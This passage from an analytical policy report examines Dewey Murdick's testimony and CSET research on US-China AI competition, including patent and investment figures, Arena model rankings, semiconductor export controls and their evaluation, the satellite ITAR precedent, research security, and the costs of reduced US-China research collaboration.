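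Murdick hedged the claim, and many others also underestimated China. *Wuhan's AI Development*, by his CSET colleagues Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025), described generative models as a niche where people had believed the American lead was uncontested. He was also partly right that China's priorities differ. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Beijing was betting on embodied AI, which means robots and other machines that act in the physical world, while most of Silicon Valley concentrated on language models. Another CSET report, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), described senior Chinese scientists' doubts that language models alone would lead to AGI. But China was able to pursue both, and *Wuhan's AI Development* found that large models still made up a significant part of its AI investment.

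In April 2025, Murdick and Vogel listed the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Baichuan among the reasons American AI policy faced a critical challenge. A month earlier, Murdick and William Hannas had published an opinion piece in The National Interest. According to CSET's notice of the piece, *Artificial Intelligence, China, and America’s Next Industrial Revolution* (2025), they discussed China's approach to AI and its lessons for American policymakers.

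### What do the other indicators show now?

The patent counts below come from Fang and colleagues. The other figures come from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) and by the Chinese business news service Caixin Global (2026).

| Indicator | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted, 2023 | 48,197 | 183,302 | Fang and colleagues |
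| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | The Next Web |
| Notable AI models | 50 | 30 | Caixin Global |

China's patent office granted 3.8 times as many AI patents as America's in 2023. (Fang and colleagues also describe the lead as about twofold, which doesn't match these figures.) This is weak evidence of any special Chinese strength in AI, because China grants more patents of every kind. AI made up 20.5 percent of all patents there and 21.2 percent in the United States. The patent ratio, like the ratio for STEM graduates, is also lower than the ratio of China's population to America's.

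AI patents are hard to compare between the two countries because neither patent office has an official category for them. The US office built a classifier, but Fang and colleagues calculate that it missed over 60 percent of AI patents and that most of those it flagged weren't about AI. Their own classifier had a precision of 97 percent and a recall of 91 percent on American patents. For Chinese patents, they could only check its labels indirectly, by testing whether the patents it selected cited American AI patents and used similar vocabulary. The vocabulary test is weak, since a classifier trained on American patents will tend to pick Chinese ones that resemble them.

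Patent counts also give every patent equal weight. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the AI Index finds that China produces more patents but the United States produces more high-impact ones. Fang and colleagues found that Chinese AI inventors draw more on American work than Americans do on Chinese work.

The United States leads China 23 to 1 in private investment, but the comparison leaves out government money. Lucas told the 2023 hearing that China was investing billions through state-financed funds. The gap in total investment must therefore be smaller, though we can't work out by how much from the private figures alone.

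The gap has narrowed most clearly between the two countries' best models. The AI Index uses scores from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000 (Fortune, 2026). Business Today (2026) reports that by March 2026 Anthropic's top model led by only 2.7 percent, and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

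Arena scores work like chess ratings and have no natural zero, so a percentage is an odd way to express this gap. If one model leads another by d points, its expected share of the votes is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 85 percent for a 300-point lead. If the top score in March 2026 was around 1,500, a lead of 2.7 percent was about 40 points, and the Chinese model would have been expected to win about 44 percent of the votes. Arena measures which answers people like, so a model can do well there and still be worse at long, difficult tasks.

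The Next Web reports that migration of AI talent to the United States has dropped by 89 percent. This figure measures only new arrivals, not how many foreign graduates stay, and the country could still have more top researchers than any other. But Murdick ranked talent first and thought America's ability to attract it was one of its greatest strengths. By his criteria, the drop should worry American policymakers more than China's lead in papers or patents.

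## What has Murdick said about export controls and research security?

Murdick's advice on talent was about strengthening the United States, while export controls, which restrict the sale of goods and technology abroad, are a way to slow China down. In October 2022, eight months before he testified to the House Science Committee, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Murdick asked whether these controls were working and said the government had no comprehensive way to find out. He neither endorsed nor opposed them.

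### Three goals that get in each other's way

In his written testimony, Murdick said he heard American leaders implicitly pursuing three goals at once:

- **Run faster:** drive innovation at home.
- **Tech protect:** impede rivals' progress in crucial areas.
- **Consumer safety:** make sure companies deploy AI safely and in line with American values.

A measure that serves one goal can hurt another. If an American company can't sell its best chips to China, it earns less from them and may have less reason to design better ones. A race to innovate fastest can hurt safety, because companies afraid of falling behind release software before it is ready.

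At the start of his testimony, Murdick described the second goal as limiting authoritarian governments' misuse of AI, but he later described it as impeding adversaries' progress. A control could slow the training of China's largest models and do little about surveillance, because a police force may be able to run face recognition on chips too weak for the controls to cover. Anyone evaluating the controls would have to decide which result to look for.

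He wanted evaluators to ask whether the controls:

1. cut off rivals' access to the capabilities in question;
2. stifle American competitiveness;
3. lead to workarounds that slow AI innovation as a whole.

Murdick was firmer about the need to work with allies, telling Representative Haley Stevens that the United States can implement export controls effectively only together with them.

### Who would do the monitoring?

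Murdick mentioned a proposed Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would compare American technology with that of other countries. He said the House and Senate were considering it along with other models, and that it could help the government respond faster to peer innovators. The bill to create the office had not become law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

He returned to the subject that September before a Senate subcommittee and called for the country to "significantly bolster analytic capabilities". According to the transcript, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Advanced Technology* (2023), he also advised against giving any new body a huge budget at the outset. He said Congress should fund it in stages and expand it as it meets clear targets, because "only in Greek mythology do complex systems spring into existence". His advice was about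 organisations to oversee AI, but it would also apply to an office that monitors export controls.

Senator Maggie Hassan asked another witness, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, about chip controls. Allen thought the October 2022 controls were one of the Biden administration's two most important foreign policy decisions that year. He told the subcommittee that the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC reportedly had 800 people working full time on replacing American technology, while the whole US export control agency had 300 people and a budget that was about to fall after inflation. Allen supported the controls far more openly than Murdick did, but he made much the same complaint, that the government was losing its ability to enforce them and to judge where they would have the intended effect.

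### How good is the satellite precedent?

Murdick's example of a control that backfired came from the satellite industry. He told Representative Brian Babin that the American share of the market dropped after the United States made rules against dealing with China. European countries and Japan developed "ITAR-free" satellites, which helped them win customers. These had no parts covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the American rules on exporting weapons.

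In his written testimony, Murdick dated a "similar situation" in the satellite industry to the 1980s, which is too early for the episode he described to Babin. In 1998, after American companies had helped investigate failed Chinese rocket launches, Congress passed a law that moved commercial communications satellites onto the munitions list from March 1999. European manufacturers later began to market ITAR-free satellites, which Chinese rockets could launch without an American licence.

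The later date doesn't weaken his argument, and the slow correction tends to support it. The government didn't move most commercial satellites back to the ordinary export list until 2014, and an office that tracked the industry's losses might have prompted it to act sooner.

The size of the damage is much less clear. Murdick gave no figure for the lost market share, and published estimates depend heavily on the starting year and on whether they count orders or revenue. Customers ordered only about 20 to 25 large communications satellites in a typical year, so a single lost order could move a country's share by four or five percentage points. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s also cut demand soon after the law took effect, and European companies were already serious competitors. The law very probably reduced American manufacturers' sales, but it can't explain the whole decline.

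CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* describes a 1980s precedent in a different industry, in which a Japanese firm sold the Soviet Union machine tools that let it build quieter submarines, and the United States responded with very tight controls. CSIS published the piece to argue against export controls on industrial goods in general, on the grounds that other countries respond by creating replacements, which undercuts American leadership. Its recent example is Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, which announced that it would use Chinese-made 5G chips in its phones.

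Europe could take satellite customers from the United States because it hadn't adopted the same restrictions, but the Netherlands and Japan, the other leading suppliers of chipmaking machines, both added their own limits in 2023. Hassan said the American controls would have been far less effective otherwise. While that coalition lasts, allied companies are less able to take the business that American ones give up, and the replacement is more likely to come from China itself, as with Huawei's phone chips. Keeping the coalition together is also a problem. Steinfeld (2025), in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, discusses the difficulty of winning allied support alongside the cost to American firms.

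### Have the chip controls worked?

Murdick's questions are hard to answer partly because the policy kept changing. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes how the Biden administration repeatedly tightened the controls. It extended them to advanced chips, manufacturing equipment and components such as high-bandwidth memory, and then to more countries. The last version, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have put complex restrictions on AI chip exports to all but 18 close allies, but the Trump administration rescinded it. A researcher can't easily measure the effect of "the controls" when the rules of 2022, 2024 and 2025 were so different. ITIF recommends a clear, consistent and bipartisan strategy.

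The best available figures suggest that China still depended on foreign chips. *AI export controls are needed to stop Chinese dominance*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a retired Air Force officer, cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's estimate that Huawei would make only about 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In 2024, China legally imported about a million chips that Nvidia, the leading American designer, had downgraded to comply with export rules.

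These numbers are weaker evidence that "export controls work" than the officer takes them to be. They show that China couldn't quickly replace a million imported chips, so a complete ban would probably hurt, but they also show how much the existing rules let through. The two figures also cover different years and count chips rather than computing power. If a Huawei chip did five times as much work as a downgraded Nvidia one, 200,000 Huawei chips would equal a million of Nvidia's, and the apparent dependence would disappear.

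The import figure also leaves out smuggled chips, because it counts only legal trade. The true number that reached China must therefore be higher, and the controls less effective, than the figure indicates. A government analyst trying to answer Murdick's first question would need to know how many chips were smuggled.

The Chinese models are mixed evidence on whether export controls worked. The shortage of computing power that Brookings described in Chinese labs is what the controls were meant to cause, but it wasn't enough to keep China far behind. China's progress doesn't prove that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how far the labs would have got with unlimited chips.

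The causes of workarounds are just as hard to identify. Allen says YMTC's 800 engineers had already been at work for more than two years in 2021, so they must have started by about 2019, some three years before the October 2022 controls. A Chinese company may look for substitutes because a control is already in force, because it expects one later, or because Beijing wants self-sufficiency anyway. If analysts blame the 2022 rules for every Chinese substitute that has appeared since, they will exaggerate the drawbacks of those rules.

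### Does it cost anything to wait for evidence?

Supporters of firm controls say delay has already helped China. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control Loopholes*, large gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment "meaningfully enabled" China's rapid progress in advanced manufacturing. The United States has tried to keep advanced AI chips from China, but not all of "the machines that make the machines". The foundation expects China to try to catch up in advanced chips within several years.

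This argument is strongest for chipmaking equipment. A chip sold to China adds one chip to its stock, but a machine can produce chips for years, and Washington can't take it back. If officials wait two years for a good study of whether a machine matters, Chinese factories may buy it in the meantime.

Acting early can also do damage that is hard to undo. For example, when the United States relaxed its satellite rules in 2014, its European competitors remained. An American chip company that loses its Chinese customers to Huawei may not get them back. Officials therefore can't treat either acting early or waiting as the safe default. There is a good case for restricting first and studying the effects afterwards when the main danger is the permanent transfer of a machine that few countries can build, but that case is much weaker for a product that China can soon make for itself.

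Murdick told senators he wanted policymakers to "simultaneously act and learn". When Senator Mitt Romney asked how much time they had, Murdick said that in some cases they had none. He was speaking of collecting reports of harm from AI, where each day's delay means less information. The same applies to export controls, because unless officials record what China buys and makes before a rule takes effect, they will have nothing to compare later figures with.

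Murdick didn't say what result should lead Congress to tighten, relax or drop a control. Without a threshold agreed in advance, both sides can cite the same figures as support, as they did in the argument over Huawei's 200,000 chips.

### What did he say about research security?

Research security means measures to stop foreign governments from misusing or improperly acquiring research done in open institutions. Murdick has said much less about it than about export controls. At the June 2023 hearing, Babin asked Murdick and Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, how the United States could keep basic AI research open while limiting the national security threats from sharing it. Matheny recommended that developers test the largest models for dangerous uses before publishing them. Babin then moved on to regulation, and Murdick never answered directly. The published record of the House Committee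 on Science, Space, and Technology has an appendix with Murdick's written answers to members' later questions, which may address the subject further.

Some of his other remarks suggest a preference for openness. He asked Congress to improve shared resources such as open-source training and pretrained models, and he wanted more foreign researchers to come to America and stay. When senators asked about quantum technology, he suggested that analysts map which advances would create a new threat and, where possible, publish the maps so that others could criticise them. But he also wrote that China uses "legal, extralegal, and occasionally illegal means" to strengthen its position. He did not set out a policy in these remarks on which research to restrict.

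He was more specific about government data. Senator James Lankford asked who would own sensitive records, such as scans of vehicles at the border, once a private company had used them to train a model. Murdick proposed a "data trust", whose overseers would have a legal duty to act in the interests of the people in the data. He recalled a Homeland Security system whose contract did not give the government ownership, so it had to pay every time it extracted its own data. Lankford then worried that a Chinese subsidiary might buy into such a company. A data trust could help if its terms barred the transfer, though Murdick didn't go into that detail.

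### The public research of China's security forces

His most substantial work in this area is *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, on which he is the first of four authors. Murdick, Chou and colleagues (2021) looked for scholarly papers by people who work for the Chinese military or police. According to CSET's description of the method, they counted a paper if an author claimed a direct working affiliation with the People's Liberation Army or either of two police-like forces, the Ministry of Public Security and the People's Armed Police.

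The security forces were publishing fewer papers overall but more and more on AI. Computer vision was the most active subfield, well ahead of language processing and robotics. This fits Murdick's later claim that surveillance was a Chinese priority, although armed forces also use computer vision to guide drones and read satellite images. The military published more of the AI papers than the police did.

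The most useful finding for research security is that 93 percent of the security forces' AI papers were published in Chinese. CSET reported this figure in a supplement that extended the work to other security-related organisations. An American university that searched only English-language papers to learn what a potential partner's colleagues were working on would therefore find about one in 14 of their papers. Murdick's 2020 comparison would have missed nearly all of this work, and ETO's current corpus, which lacks CNKI, probably misses much of it too.

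The method can only find public papers whose authors state where they work. It misses secret projects and civilian professors who have military funding but list only a university. A rise in the number of AI papers could mean that the security forces have become more willing to publish, not that they are doing more AI research. The study is better at showing which subjects these organisations discuss openly than at measuring how capable they are.

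### What might less collaboration cost?

Restricting research with China could protect sensitive work, but the United States could also lose good papers. Figures in CSET's post on best practices help estimate that loss. Across all fields from 2010 to 2022, 33 percent of China's papers with foreign co-authors were highly cited, meaning in the top 10 percent by citations, compared with 10 percent of its other papers, roughly the rate expected of average papers. An earlier CSET report found that collaborative papers had an advantage in other countries too, but that the gap was largest for China.

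These figures cover foreign partners of every nationality. CSET found that US–China collaborations made up 28 percent of highly cited American AI papers in 2021 and about 17 percent of highly cited Chinese ones.

The same joint papers count toward both countries' totals, so the two percentages also give the ratio between those totals. For every 100 highly cited American papers, 28 were joint. Those 28 were 17 percent of China's total, so China had about 165. Without the joint papers, the United States would have 72 and China about 137, and China's lead would grow from about 1.6 times the American total to about 1.9 times. A complete end to collaboration would remove a larger share of America's top AI papers than of China's.

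That calculation gives something close to the worst case, because researchers who could no longer work together would write other papers, some of them highly cited. The higher citation of joint papers also doesn't prove that collaboration makes research better. Strong researchers find foreign partners more easily and might have written influential papers without them. Joint papers can also reach more readers because their authors have contacts in two countries. Language probably explains part of the 33-to-10 gap too, since papers in Chinese are unlikely to have foreign co-authors or many foreign readers.

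A fairer test would compare papers that the same researchers wrote with and without foreign partners, or their work before and after a restriction. CSET's figures don't allow either comparison, but they suggest that a broad ban would be a poor way to hold China back, because much of China's gain on the United States in highly cited AI research came from papers with no foreign co-authors.
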